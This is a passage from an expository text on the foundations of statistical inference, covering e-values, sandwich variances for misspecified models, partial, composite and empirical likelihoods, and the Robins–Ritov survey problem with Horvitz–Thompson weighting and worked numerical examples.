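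The new definition also does not block Birnbaum's proof, which Vos deliberately sets aside. The mixture experiment has one family of distributions, and the two outcomes that Birnbaum merges have proportional likelihoods on that family, so the weak principle, which Vos accepts, makes them equivalent. Conditionality then extends the equivalence to the separate experiments. Anyone who wants to avoid the conclusion must still reject Birnbaum's form of conditionality.

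The different standardized scores are unlikely to persuade anyone either. People who accept the strong principle already expect Fisher information to depend on the design and do not count it as part of the evidence.

Vos does identify what the two sides disagree about. He proposes the name "parameter principle", because those who accept the strong form believe a shared parameter settles the question, and those who reject it do not. His argument is also a useful warning for cases where two models share only the name of a parameter. A "typical income" could be the mean of an exponential model or the median of a lognormal one, and proportional likelihood formulas would not make these the same quantity. *Philosophical foundations of statistics* cites Inge Helland's related view that the likelihood principle is less controversial when tied to a fixed context.

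### E-values and the E-principle

Vos's definition assumes a dominating measure, so it does not apply to the family of all distributions. In *The E-measure*, Koning (2026) offers a replacement for the likelihood principle that does not need a dominating measure.

An e-value is a number from zero to infinity that measures the evidence against a hypothesis, with larger numbers meaning more evidence. It is valid if the rule that produces it from the data gives at most 1 on average whenever the hypothesis is true. A true hypothesis therefore has at most a 1/k chance of receiving an e-value of k or more. Likelihood ratios are a familiar source of e-values. For nine heads and three tails, the ratio of θ = 0.75 to θ = 0.5 was 4.8, which is a valid e-value against a fair coin. Multiplying the ratio for each possible result by the fair coin's probability of that result gives the result's probability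 under θ = 0.75. These probabilities add up to 1, so the ratio averages 1 when the coin is fair.

Koning's E-measure gives an e-value for every hypothesis in a chosen class. By its closure rule, the evidence against a hypothesis equals the least evidence against any of the hypotheses that make it up. If the evidence is 4 against one distribution and 2 against another, it is 2 against the claim that one or the other is true. Koning's proposed E-principle is to present all the relevant evidence as an E-measure, where the class of hypotheses determines what is relevant. Someone making a decision, for example, doesn't need to distinguish between two distributions if every option has the same consequences under both.

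The likelihood function fits into this scheme. Given a reference distribution chosen in advance, the e-value against each distribution P can be defined as the reference density of the observed data divided by their density under P. As a function of P, this ratio is proportional to the reciprocal of the likelihood. With θ = 0.75 as the reference, nine heads and three tails give an e-value of 4.8 against θ = 0.5. By closure, they also give 4.8 against "θ is at most 0.5", since every smaller θ fits worse. The law of likelihood gives no figure for a claim like this. If the reference distribution assumes the same stopping plan as the actual tosses, the e-values are the same whether the plan was twelve tosses or tossing until the third tail.

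The E-principle still treats the evidence as a function over all the hypotheses of interest, but the constant factor, which the likelihood principle ignores, now matters. For example, if the reference had been a fair coin, the e-value against a fair coin would have been 1, whatever the data.

The E-principle makes a bigger change by allowing results with proportional likelihoods to receive different e-values. Koning counts an ordinary 5% test as an e-value, equal to 20 if the test rejects and 0 if it does not. This is valid because a true hypothesis receives a 20 at most 5% of the time. Suppose a coin lands heads nine times and tails three times. The one-sided test rejects the hypothesis that the coin is fair if the plan was to toss until the third tail, but not if the plan was to toss twelve times, so the same result gives an e-value of 20 under the first plan and 0 under the second. Koning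 describes the E-principle as an extension of the likelihood principle. It extends the loose statement that the likelihood contains all the evidence, but drops Birnbaum's requirement that results with proportional likelihoods count as equal evidence, which was the controversial part.

In return, it works where there is no dominating measure. Koning suggests using a different E-measure in such cases, or a coarser class of hypotheses. For the town, the statistician could consider only claims that the mean income is at most some amount m. If such a claim is true, a household's income divided by m averages at most 1, so it is a valid e-value. She can multiply the e-values from independent households. Against the claim that the mean is at most £10,000, the three incomes give 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. The whole-distribution likelihood also gave 24, but she now knows that a product of 24 or more would have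 probability at most 1/24 if the claim were true. She did not need a density or any assumption about the shape of the distribution.

E-values do no better than likelihood at ruling out a high mean. A tiny share of enormous incomes would raise any town's mean above £1 million while hardly changing the samples a statistician is likely to draw. A valid e-value against "the mean is at least £1 million" must therefore average at most 1 in every town, including the poorest, so it cannot be expected to grow when the claim is false. To rule out a high mean, the statistician has to assume something more about P, such as an upper limit on incomes.

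## Likelihoods built from wrong or incomplete models

A statistician who doubts her model, or has only part of one, can still use a working likelihood for inference. She needs to know what quantity she is estimating and how precise her estimate is, and both can change when the model is wrong.

### What a wrong model estimates

Suppose independent observations come from a distribution P that may lie outside the model. As the sample grows, the maximum likelihood estimate converges to θ*, called the pseudo-true value, which maximizes the average of log f(x | θ) under P. This is also the value that brings the model closest to P in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

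For a Poisson model with mean λ, the log-likelihood of one count x is x log λ − λ, plus a term that doesn't depend on λ. If the true distribution P has mean m, the average log-likelihood under P is m log λ − λ, plus a term that doesn't depend on λ, and it peaks at λ = m. The Poisson estimate therefore converges to the true mean even if the distribution of the counts is far from Poisson.

To find the precision, let u(x, θ) be the slope of log f(x | θ) in θ, called the score. Let J be the variance of the score at θ*, and let H be the average of −u′, the curvature of the log-likelihood, both under P. The estimate θ̂ makes the scores add up to zero. Close to θ*,

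0 = Σ u(xᵢ, θ̂) ≈ Σ u(xᵢ, θ*) − nH(θ̂ − θ*),

so θ̂ − θ* is roughly Σ u(xᵢ, θ*)/(nH). The scores at θ* average zero under P, and the sum of n of them has variance nJ. Hence

Var(θ̂) ≈ nJ/(nH)² = J/(nH²).

With several parameters, H and J are matrices and the formula becomes H⁻¹JH⁻¹/n. People call this the sandwich variance because J sits between two copies of H⁻¹.

In a correct model, J = H. This is Bartlett's second identity, and it follows from twice differentiating the equation that says the probabilities add up to one for every θ. The variance is then 1/(nH), so the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak gives the standard error. Stafford (1996), in *A robust adjustment of the profile likelihood*, points out that when this identity fails, the usual variance estimates are wrong even where the estimate itself is still good.

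### Five counts with a mean of six

For the Poisson model, H = 1/m and J = v/m², where v is the variance of P. The sandwich variance is therefore v/n, the ordinary variance of an average, while the variance based on the curvature alone is m/n. The two agree only if the variance of the counts equals their mean, as it does in a Poisson distribution.

The counts 1, 2, 3, 10, 14 and the counts 5, 6, 6, 6, 7 both add up to 30, so both have a Poisson likelihood proportional to λ³⁰e^(−5λ). The second set is about 16,800 times as probable as the first at every λ. Both sets therefore give an estimate of 6, with a standard error of √(6/5) = 1.10. But their sample variances are 32.5 and 0.5, which give standard errors of √(32.5/5) = 2.55 and √(0.5/5) = 0.32.

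An analyst who accepts the Poisson model and follows the likelihood principle should report 1.10 both times. Even the weak principle requires this, because the two sets are outcomes of the same experiment. Under the model, given a total of 30, the events divide among the five counts like 30 balls thrown at random into five boxes, whatever λ is, so the spread contains no information about λ.

Most analysts who saw these data would stop accepting the Poisson model. If thirty balls were thrown at random into five boxes, the counts would be at least as uneven as the first set with probability below 0.001, and at least as even as the second with probability 0.027. Someone who doubts the model for this reason is considering a larger parameter, perhaps the whole distribution P. The likelihoods are then P(1)P(2)P(3)P(10)P(14) and P(5)P(6)³P(7). These are not proportional, so she can report unequal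 standard errors without giving up the likelihood principle, which required equal ones only under the Poisson model. The principle does not provide the new standard errors, which come from the sampling distribution of the average.

But five counts are very few for estimating a variance, and if the Poisson model is true, 0.32 is much too small. Hoff and Wakefield (2012), in *Bayesian sandwich posteriors for pseudo-true parameters*, warn that sandwich intervals can behave poorly in small samples, partly because they treat the estimated variance as if it were known. The usual correction for five normal observations is to extend the interval 2.78 standard errors either side of the average instead of 1.96. Hoff and Wakefield instead build a posterior from the sandwich sampling distribution and average over the uncertainty about the variance.

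An ordinary Bayesian posterior has the same problem as the Poisson standard error. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) describes a theorem of Bas Kleijn and Aad van der Vaart showing that the posterior from a wrong model is approximately normal in large samples but takes its variance from the curvature of the log-likelihood alone. For counts with mean 6, a 95% interval from the Poisson posterior would contain the true mean only about 60% of the time if their variance were 32.5, and practically always if it were 0.5. *A Bayesian 'sandwich' for variance estimation* (2022) attributes one remedy to the econometrician Ulrich Müller, which is to replace the likelihood with a normal curve centred on the estimate, with the sandwich variance.

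Royall and Tsou (2003), in *Interpreting statistical evidence by using imperfect models*, adjust the likelihood so that strong misleading evidence stays rare when the model fails. For one parameter, the adjustment raises the likelihood to the power H/J, which is m/v in the Poisson case. The estimated power is 0.18 for the scattered counts and 12 for the even ones. The Poisson likelihood favours λ = 6 over λ = 4 by 8.7 to one in both sets. After the adjustment, the ratio is 1.5 for the scattered counts and about 190 billion for the even ones, which is far more than five observations can support. The method is more reliable in large samples. *Universal surrogate likelihood functions for nonnegative continuous data* (2015) shows that, as the sample grows, a corrected Poisson likelihood comes to match the profile likelihood for the mean (the likelihood maximized over everything else), even for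 data that are not counts.

None of these corrections changes the quantity being estimated, or as *The Statistical Compass* (2026) puts it, "Variance robustness is not target robustness." In the town of five households, a sandwich formula would give a more reliable standard error for the £47,000 figure, but that figure would still not be the median. This was the statistician David Freedman's main complaint in *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* (2012). He argued that if the model is nearly right, the usual standard errors are nearly right too, and if it is badly wrong, its parameter may not be worth estimating. That is a fair objection to using the sandwich routinely, but a badly wrong model can still have a parameter worth estimating, as when the analyst wants the mean and fits a Poisson model.

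### Specifying only a mean and a variance

An analyst who trusts the Poisson formula only for the mean might prefer to assume no more than she needs. For a quasi-likelihood, which Robert Wedderburn introduced in 1974, she specifies how the mean μ depends on the parameters and how the variance depends on the mean, say as φV(μ). She leaves the rest of the distribution open. In place of the log-likelihood she uses

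Q(μ) = Σ ∫ (xᵢ − t)/(φV(t)) dt, with each integral running from xᵢ to μ.

If the variance is proportional to the mean, so that V(t) = t, this equals Σ(xᵢ log μ − μ)/φ plus a constant. It is the Poisson log-likelihood divided by φ. Estimating φ by the sample variance divided by the mean gives 5.4 for the scattered counts and 0.083 for the even ones, and the standard errors are again 2.55 and 0.32.

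The exponential of Q is generally not the probability of the data. With φ = 5.4, it is the likelihood for 5.4 times a Poisson count, but that quantity can only be 0, 5.4, 10.8 and so on, never 1, 2 or 3. The curvature of Q still measures information if the assumed variance is right, because the variance of the slope of Q then equals the average curvature.

A more general approach keeps only a moment condition and solves its sample version, the estimating equation Σ g(θ, xᵢ) = 0. Taking g = x − θ gives the sample mean. The derivation of the sandwich variance does not require the score u to come from a probability density, so the formula still works with g in place of u. The curvature, which is now the slope of Σ g, no longer measures precision by itself because the scale of g is arbitrary. Doubling g doubles the slope but leaves the solution and its sandwich variance unchanged.

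Lee and Nelder dispute the common claim that these methods assume only a mean and a variance. They had shown earlier that the quasi-likelihood equations also satisfy the conditions on higher moments of a standard family of distributions, whenever a family with that mean and variance exists. In their view, people who describe the method as less sensitive to assumptions are making an unfair comparison. The objection matters more for efficiency than for validity. If the higher moments differ from those of the standard family, the equation for the mean is still correct on average, but another equation might use the data better.

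### Cox's partial likelihood

In medical research, the missing part of the model is often how the death rate changes over time. Cox (1972), in *Regression Models and Life-Tables*, assumed that a patient with characteristic x who is still alive at time t has a death rate, or hazard, of

h(t | x) = h₀(t) exp(βx).

The baseline hazard h₀ can be any function of time. The parameter of interest is β, since exp(β) is the ratio of death rates between patients whose x differs by one.

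Cox's idea was to look only at who dies at each death, not at when the deaths happen. If one patient dies at a given moment, the probability that it is patient i, out of the set Rᵢ of patients still under observation, is exp(βxᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(βxₖ) over Rᵢ. The baseline hazard cancels. Multiplying over the deaths gives

L(β) = ∏ exp(βxᵢ) / Σ exp(βxₖ).

Suppose that patients A, B and C die in that order and that only B carries a certain gene variant. With ψ = exp(β), the three factors are 1/(2 + ψ), ψ/(1 + ψ) and 1. Their product peaks at ψ = √2, so the estimate is that carriers die at about 1.41 times the rate of others. The estimate is the same whether C outlived B by a day or by thirty years.

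Cox called this function a conditional likelihood. In the discussion of his paper, John Kalbfleisch and Ross Prentice asked what it was conditional on. The first factor is calculated with the later death times unknown and the second with the first death given, so the product is not the probability of the data given any one event. They also found that if every patient's death is observed and x does not change over time, the product is the probability of the order of deaths. In the example, the probabilities of the six possible orders add to one for every ψ. Cox renamed the function "partial likelihood" in 1975, although Reid, in *On Partial Likelihood*, recalls him still grumbling that it was a form of conditional likelihood.

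The curvature of the log partial likelihood measures information, which is unusual for a likelihood built from an incomplete model. Each factor is a probability given everything that happened before, so its score averages zero given the past and is uncorrelated with the earlier scores. Bartlett's second identity therefore holds for the product as well as for each factor. Wong's *Theory of Partial Likelihood* (1986) gives general conditions under which the resulting estimates are consistent and approximately normal. Cox used the curvature at the observed data, not its average over possible data. To calculate the average, he would have needed to know when patients who died would have left the study if they had lived. He wrote that this "might well be thought irrelevant", and supporters of the likelihood principle would agree.

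They might object more to the discarded times. Dennis Lindley considered one treated patient who dies at time 1 and one untreated patient who is alive when last seen at time 2. The partial likelihood is ψ/(1 + ψ). Assuming a constant baseline hazard and averaging over its unknown level with Lindley's prior gives a likelihood of ψ/(2 + ψ). If the untreated patient had been alive at time 100, this would be ψ/(100 + ψ), and a tenfold hazard ratio would have 9.2 times the likelihood of a ratio of one, instead of 2.5 times. With the partial likelihood, the figure is 1.8 in both cases. Cox replied that if h₀ can be anything, it could be zero between deaths, and then long survival would be no evidence about the hazard ratio. This is convincing if the analyst knows nothing about h₀, but doctors usually know something. In the same discussion, Norman Breslow defended Cox's method differently. He wrote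 down a full likelihood with a baseline hazard that is constant between deaths, and maximizing it over the baseline led to Cox's estimate of β.

The remaining assumption, that the ratio of hazards stays constant, can also fail. Reid discusses a trial of two treatments for septic shock, in which 74 of 212 patients died within 28 days on the new treatment and 92 of 212 on the old one. The partial likelihood gave a hazard ratio of 0.75 with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.02, and the investigators concluded that the new treatment "did not reduce" mortality. A conventional analysis of who was alive after 28 days, which ignores the survival times, gave an interval that ruled out equal mortality. The statistician Steffen Lauritzen suggested to Reid that the two analyses could disagree in this way if the hazards crossed during the 28 days.

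### Composite likelihood

Sometimes a statistician can write down a full model but cannot compute its likelihood, or trusts it only for a few measurements at a time. Suppose each of n people provides q related measurements. A pairwise likelihood uses the joint density f₂ of each pair and ignores how three or more measurements go together:

log L(θ) = Σᵢ Σ log f₂(yᵢₛ, yᵢₜ | θ), with the inner sum over all pairs s < t.

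Reid gives the example of repeated yes-or-no responses with hidden differences between people. The full likelihood requires an integral over those differences for every person, while each pair of responses requires only a two-dimensional normal distribution. Other composite likelihoods multiply different small pieces, such as the probability of the value at one site given its neighbours in the pseudo-likelihood that Julian Besag proposed for spatial data in 1974.

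The product of the pairwise probabilities is not the probability of the data, because each measurement appears in several pairs. Suppose we have five independent measurements of θ with variance 1. Each appears in four pairs, so the pairwise likelihood is the true likelihood raised to the fourth power. Its peak is in the right place, but its curvature is four times too large, so the standard error is half what it should be. The sandwich formula corrects this exactly, because H is four times too large and J is sixteen times too large. In realistic cases, the measurements depend on one another, and raising the function to a single power cannot correct it for all parameters at once. Reid explains that the usual likelihood ratio statistic then no longer follows its standard chi-squared distribution.

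### Empirical likelihood

For an empirical likelihood, which Art Owen developed in 1988, the statistician specifies only a moment condition such as "the mean is θ". She considers distributions that put probabilities pᵢ on the observed values and finds the one that makes the sample most probable while satisfying the condition:

R(θ) = max ∏ npᵢ, subject to Σ pᵢ = 1 and Σ pᵢ g(θ, xᵢ) = 0.

Without the condition, the best choice is pᵢ = 1/n, so R compares the best distribution with mean θ to the best distribution overall. The following figures are for a mean of 6.5, relative to the maximum at 6.

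| Function | 1, 2, 3, 10, 14 | 5, 6, 6, 6, 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson likelihood | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Poisson likelihood raised to the power m/v | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| Empirical likelihood | 0.98 | 0.22 |

The empirical likelihood adjusts to the spread of the data without a separate correction. Near its peak, −2 log R(θ) is approximately n(x̄ − θ)² divided by the sample variance, so its curvature measures information in large samples. In small samples, it can greatly understate the uncertainty. For the even counts, R is zero at a mean of 7 or more, because no weighting of values up to 7 has a mean above 7, and a mean of exactly 7 requires zero weight on all counts but one.

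For any fixed θ, ∏ pᵢ is the probability of the sample under some distribution. But that distribution depends on the sample, so a statistician could not have written down the probabilities behind R(θ) before seeing the data. R(θ) is a profile of the likelihood for the whole distribution P, with P restricted to the observed values so that R(θ) can rule out a high mean.

### Using these functions in Bayes' theorem

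Reid argues that Bayes' rule does not apply to a partial, profile or composite likelihood that is not the probability of an observable event, so multiplying such a likelihood by a prior does not give a posterior. Adjustments exist, but she warns that they are not straightforward.

John Monahan and Dennis Boos proposed a test in 1992, which Luo, Stephens and colleagues (2021) explain in *Non-parametric Bayesian inference via loss functions under model misspecification*. One draws a value of θ from the prior, simulates data from the true distribution for that θ, computes the supposed posterior, and records H, the probability that this posterior puts below the drawn θ. This H is unrelated to the curvature. One then repeats the procedure many times. In a genuine Bayesian analysis, θ given the data follows the posterior, so H is uniform between 0 and 1. A function passes if H is uniform for every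 continuous prior, and its posterior is then "valid by coverage".

The pairwise likelihood for five independent measurements fails because its posterior is half as wide as it should be. H therefore falls too often near 0 and 1, and with a very wide prior a 95% interval contains the true θ only 67% of the time. Miller (2019), in *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors*, finds that composite likelihoods in general usually give a posterior that concentrates on the right value if the component models are correct, but that its intervals usually have the wrong coverage unless one adjusts them. *Calibrated Bayesian inference for random fields on large irregular domains* (2025) reports the same problem with an approximate likelihood for spatial data, and a large improvement after an adjustment taken from composite likelihood methods.

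McAlinn and Takanashi check instead whether an exponentiated loss has the same total over all possible data for every θ, as it must to be a likelihood for some model. If the measurements are normal, the pairwise likelihood in this example passes, because the fourth power of a normal density with variance 1 is proportional to a normal density with variance 1/4. It is a valid likelihood for measurements with half the standard deviation of the real ones. Of the two checks, only the coverage test detects that it overstates the precision of the real measurements.

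Passing the coverage test is not enough either, because the test detects false precision but not wasted information. An analyst who ignores the data and always reports her prior passes perfectly, since θ came from the prior. So does one who throws away half the data and uses the correct likelihood for the rest. The test also requires a true distribution to simulate from, which an analyst with an incomplete model lacks. In practice she has to try several plausible distributions and hope that the truth resembles them.

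Nicole Lazar used this test in 2003 to ask whether an empirical likelihood can replace the ordinary one in Bayes' theorem. Her simulations were encouraging, but they could cover only particular distributions and priors. *A scalable Bayesian double machine learning framework* (2025) had no formal proof that the posterior was valid, so it applied the test to three versions of a generalised empirical likelihood for a regression effect. H was close to uniform for all three.

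Susanne Schennach gave a more principled argument in 2005. She used weights proportional to exp(t g(θ, xᵢ)), with t set so that the moment condition holds. She showed that the product of these weights is a limit of Bayesian analyses with a prior on the whole distribution. For the even counts, her function is 0.18 at a mean of 6.5, compared with 0.22 for Owen's. Her result explains why such a function can behave like a likelihood, although a Bayesian would still have to find that particular prior reasonable.

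### Colon cancer and 15,608 genetic markers

Bissiri and colleagues used a partial likelihood to study survival after colon cancer. Their data were survival times for 918 patients, some of whom were still alive when last seen, and genotypes at 15,608 markers on one chromosome that earlier work had linked to survival. At each marker, a patient has 0, 1 or 2 copies of a variant. A standard Bayesian analysis would need a prior for the entire baseline hazard, and its conclusions about the genes can be sensitive to that prior.

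They avoided this by using the negative log partial likelihood as a loss function and multiplying exp(−loss) by a prior on β alone, which their general theory of loss-based updating permits. The prior for each β was normal with mean 0 and variance 0.5, which gives a 95% probability that each extra copy multiplies the death rate by between 1/4 and 4.

They first examined one marker at a time. For each, they averaged the partial likelihood over the prior and divided by its value at β = 0, which gives a kind of Bayes factor for an effect. The evidence was strong around marker 10,000. The Bayes factors largely agreed with p-values from ordinary partial-likelihood tests, especially for the strongest markers. They agreed less for weaker markers, where rare variants had large standard errors and less extreme Bayes factors.

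Neighbouring markers are highly correlated, so a cluster of strong results could come from one gene or several. The second analysis therefore considered 800 markers around the peak together. Each marker had a prior probability of 1/800 of having any effect, so the expected number of relevant markers was one. A simulation of 100,000 steps, with the first 10,000 discarded, searched the possible combinations by adding, removing or swapping markers. The analysis found overwhelming evidence for a single marker near position 10,200 and weaker signs of separate effects in a couple of other regions.

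Nobody knows which markers affect survival in these patients, so the study is better evidence that the method is practical than that its probabilities are accurate. Bissiri and colleagues set the learning rate η to 1 because they considered the partial likelihood a well-motivated substitute for the full likelihood. The better reason is that the partial likelihood's curvature measures information correctly when the hazards are proportional. Setting η to 1 with a pairwise likelihood would have made the evidence for each marker look far too strong.

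## Known sampling probabilities that drop out of the likelihood

A working likelihood replaces probabilities that the statistician does not know. In a survey, by contrast, the statistician may know exactly how likely each person was to enter the sample, yet these probabilities cancel out of the likelihood, even when they matter a great deal.

### The Robins–Ritov problem

The standard example comes from Robins and Ritov (1997), *Toward a curse of dimensionality appropriate (CODA) asymptotic theory for semi-parametric models*. Suppose a health service wants to know what share of adults have had a certain infection. It draws n adults at random from a register that lists each person's covariates X, such as age, address and medical history. Blood tests are expensive, so the service uses a computer to select at random which of these adults to test. It tests a person with covariates x with probability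 g(x), and it knows the function g because it chose it.

For each person, let R be 1 if the computer picks them for testing and Y be 1 if they have had the infection, with each 0 otherwise. The health service sees Y only when R = 1. Given X, the computer's choice does not depend on Y. The infection rate among people with covariates x is β(x) = E(Y | X = x), which can be any function with values between 0 and 1. The target is μ = E(Y), the average of β(X) over the population. The model is partly specified because it fixes g and leaves β free.

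If p(x) is the known distribution of the covariates, one person contributes

p(x) × g(x)ʳ (1 − g(x))¹⁻ʳ × [β(x)ʸ (1 − β(x))¹⁻ʸ]ʳ

to the likelihood. The exponent r on the last factor removes it for people without a test. Neither p nor g involves β, so multiplying over everybody gives

L(β) ∝ ∏ β(xᵢ)^yᵢ (1 − β(xᵢ))^(1−yᵢ), with the product over tested people only.

The function g has dropped out of the likelihood, just as the factor for a stopping rule does. The likelihood principle therefore implies that two surveys with different testing probabilities and the same record provide the same evidence about β, and so about μ.

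### Horvitz–Thompson weighting

Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson proposed an estimator in 1952 that depends directly on g. It counts each tested person 1/g(x) times, so that someone with a one in ten chance of a test stands for ten people:

μ̂ = (1/n) Σ RᵢYᵢ/g(Xᵢ).

Because R and Y are independent given X, each term has the right average:

E[RY/g(X)] = E[E(R | X) E(Y | X)/g(X)] = E[g(X)β(X)/g(X)] = E[β(X)] = μ.

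The estimator is therefore unbiased for every possible β. For the variance, note that R and Y are 0 or 1, so the square of RY/g(X) averages E[β(X)/g(X)]. If g is never below some positive number δ, then

Var(μ̂) = (E[β(X)/g(X)] − μ²)/n ≤ 1/(nδ).

This bound holds however irregular β is. Robins and Wasserman (2012), in *Robins and Wasserman Respond to a Nobel Prize Winner*, also give a confidence interval that needs no large-sample approximation. The interval is μ̂ ± √(log(2/α)/(2nδ²)), and it contains μ with probability at least 1 − α, whatever β is. With δ = 0.1, about 74,000 people are enough for a 95% interval of μ̂ ± 0.05.

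### A million strata

Twenty yes-or-no covariates divide the population into about a million strata of people with identical answers. Suppose the strata are equally large. In half of them, the testing probability is 0.9 and the infection rate is 0.2. In the other half, where tests cost more, the testing probability is 0.1 and the infection rate is 0.8, so the true μ is 0.5.

A sample of 10,000 people would typically contain 5,000 from each half. The computer tests 4,500 in the first half, of whom 900 are positive, and 500 in the second half, of whom 400 are positive. The average among tested people is 1,300/5,000 = 0.26, with an apparent standard error of only 0.006. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate is

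(900/0.9 + 400/0.1)/10,000 = (1,000 + 4,000)/10,000 = 0.5,

with a standard error of 0.020. A common modification, due to Jaroslav Hájek, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. It also gives 0.5 here and reduces the standard error to 0.012.

The likelihood function reflects the difference between the two halves, since the likelihood of the true β is about 10¹⁵⁸ times that of a constant rate of 0.26. But the 5,000 tested people come from at most 0.5% of the strata. Any function that agrees with the true β on those strata has exactly the same likelihood, whatever its values elsewhere, so values of μ from about 0.001 to 0.996 fit equally well. Estimating μ requires some link between the strata with tests and those without, which the likelihood does not provide.

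### What Robins and Ritov proved

An estimator is consistent if it comes arbitrarily close to the truth as the sample grows. It is uniformly consistent if, for any margin of error, one sample size is large enough for every distribution the model allows. Without uniformity, the required sample size may depend on the unknown β, so the statistician cannot tell whether she has reached it. Robins and Ritov showed that an estimator of μ must use the selection probabilities if it is uniformly consistent, or if its error shrinks like some power of n, however slowly.

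The infection survey shows why if we compare its population with a second one, where the infection rate is 0.26 in every stratum. In both, the computer tests half the sample and 26% of tested people are positive. If hardly any two people share a stratum, and the statistician does not know which strata have which testing probability, her data look the same in both populations. Yet μ is 0.5 in the first and 0.26 in the second. No estimate can be within 0.12 of both values, so an estimator that ignores g must miss by at least that much, at least half the time, in one of the populations. Ritov, Bickel and colleagues (2014) prove the one-dimensional case in *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models* with a similar pair of populations, making the strata finer as n grows so that people still rarely share one.

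Randomised trials have the same structure when the chance of treatment depends on covariates, because researchers observe the outcome under treatment only for patients who received it. Robins and Ritov showed that a statistician who ignores the assignment probabilities cannot produce 95% intervals that shrink as samples grow and also cover the true effect in at least 95% of the trials analysed over a career. They used the probabilities to construct intervals that do both.

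Aronow, Robins and colleagues (2021), in *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are*, simulated an extreme case. They divided a covariate's range into 100 times as many bins as there were patients. The chance of treatment and the chance of a good outcome were both 0.1 in one bin and 0.9 in the next, alternating across the range. The treatment had no effect, but simply comparing the two groups would give success rates of 0.82 with treatment and 0.18 without it. Methods that used the true assignment probabilities had clearly smaller errors than those that did not.

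In their 1997 abstract, Robins and Ritov say only that they "discuss whether" their results are "a fatal blow to the likelihood principle". Aronow and colleagues say the result demonstrates that the principle fails in infinite-dimensional problems. Robins and Wasserman, who had presented a simplified version in a 2000 review, concluded in 2012 that Bayesian inference fails in this example unless the analyst manipulates it to imitate a frequentist answer.

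The theorem does not contradict the likelihood principle, because the principle does not guarantee uniform consistency. Uniform consistency is a property of a method over samples that might have occurred, and people who accept the principle do not count such properties as evidence. The case resembles optional stopping, where an experimenter who follows the principle can also lose a guarantee. But the loss is harder to dismiss here, because nobody is sampling until they get the result they want, and a carefully run survey could produce an estimate of 0.26 when the true value is 0.5.

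### Two surveys with the same record

Horvitz–Thompson weighting violates the likelihood principle. Suppose a second survey tested each person with probability 0.5 and happened to test the same people and get the same results. The two likelihood functions would be proportional, but the Horvitz–Thompson estimate is 0.5 for the first survey and (1,300/0.5)/10,000 = 0.26 for the second.

The estimate of 0.26 from the second survey is poor because it does not adjust for a visible imbalance in who was tested. By extraordinary bad luck, the computer tested 90% of the people in one half of the strata and 10% in the other. A statistician who calculated the infection rate separately in each half, 0.2 and 0.8, and averaged the two would get 0.5 from either survey. She would be conditioning on who was tested, which is ancillary because its distribution depends only on g and the covariates. She would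 also satisfy the likelihood principle, provided she would have split the strata this way under either design.

A million strata can be divided into halves in an enormous number of ways, so it is difficult to know where to split them. The first survey's g identifies the split that matters, but g can't do this in the second survey because it is constant.

### Sims's Bayesian answers

The economist Christopher Sims defended the Bayesian side in a paper on Wasserman's version of the problem. His answers come after the table, which shows the results of applying some standard priors to the survey and to a second population with infection rates of 0.1 and 0.5 instead of 0.2 and 0.8.

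| Estimate of μ | Rates 0.2 and 0.8 | Rates 0.1 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Average of tested people | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Horvitz–Thompson | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Bayesian, independent uniform prior for each stratum | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bayesian, all strata share one unknown average | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Bayesian, a separate unknown average for each value of g | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Each independent uniform prior allows any infection rate, but before anyone is tested, the priors together imply a 95% probability that the average of the million rates lies within 0.0006 of 0.5. The 5,000 test results barely change that distribution, so the estimate stays near 0.5. It is right in the first population only because the true average there happens to be near 0.5.

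If the prior assumes that all strata share one unknown average, the Bayesian can learn from the tests but treats the tested people as typical. That works if everybody has the same chance of being tested. According to Robins and Wasserman, William Ericson showed in 1969 that a suitable prior of this kind then does as well as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. If the chances are unequal, the posterior concentrates on the wrong value.

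Sims's first proposal was to replace each person's data with the single number Z = RY/g(X) and discard the rest. In the survey, Z is 10 for 400 people, 1.11 for 900 and 0 for the other 8,700. The mean of Z is μ, so a Bayesian who puts a prior on the probabilities of these three values gets a posterior centred close to 0.5. This is a genuine Bayesian analysis of the reduced data, but Robins and Wasserman object that it is odd for a Bayesian to throw data away, and that g affects the answer only through the definition of Z. The proposal also conflicts with the likelihood principle if the full record is still available. The Z values are not sufficient for β, so the evidence in Z cannot be treated as the evidence in the survey.

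Sims also pointed out that the likelihood contains so little information about μ because β is not assumed to be smooth. If the infection rate changed only gradually with a single covariate such as age, tests on 40-year-olds would help estimate the rate among 41-year-olds. Ritov and colleagues agree that if β belongs to a smooth model with a few parameters, the Bayesian estimate is better than the Horvitz–Thompson estimate.

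With many covariates, a smoothness assumption has to be much stronger to help. Each of the million strata has 20 neighbours that differ from it in one answer, and only about one such neighbourhood in ten contains a person the survey tested. To find half a dozen tested people, the statistician has to include strata that differ in up to three answers and assume that the infection rate is similar in all of them. Robins and Wasserman had in mind 100,000 covariates and 1,000 people, and they argue that a prior smooth enough to be useful in that case would introduce a huge bias. Their argument is persuasive if β can be anything, though many analysts would accept that most of their covariates hardly matter.

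### Priors that depend on the design

The analysis in the last row of the table gives the right answer in both populations. Its prior allows people with different testing probabilities to have different infection rates, so the prior depends on g. Whether such a prior violates the likelihood principle depends on why it depends on g.

Suppose the official who chose g suspected that infection was common in remote areas, where testing is expensive. Then g is evidence about β. A Bayesian can represent this with one joint prior for β and g, fixed in advance, and treat g as a further observation. The probability of observing g depends on β and therefore does not cancel, so surveys with different g no longer have proportional likelihoods. This does not violate the likelihood principle, which applies only when likelihoods are proportional. Birnbaum's proof likewise requires that the choice of experiment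 give no information about the parameter.

If g carries no such information, a Bayesian who changes her prior for β when g changes violates the likelihood principle, just as a user of Jeffreys's prior does, because she will draw different conclusions from proportional likelihoods.

Robins and Ritov argued that a sincere Bayesian usually ends up in this second situation. In Robins and Wasserman's account of the argument, she asks the official for all his opinions about β, but not about g. Once she knows his opinions, she learns nothing more about infection rates from g, so her prior for β should not depend on g. She may still be certain that β and g are correlated across people. If she knows that both rise with age, for example, learning the exact g need not change her view of β.

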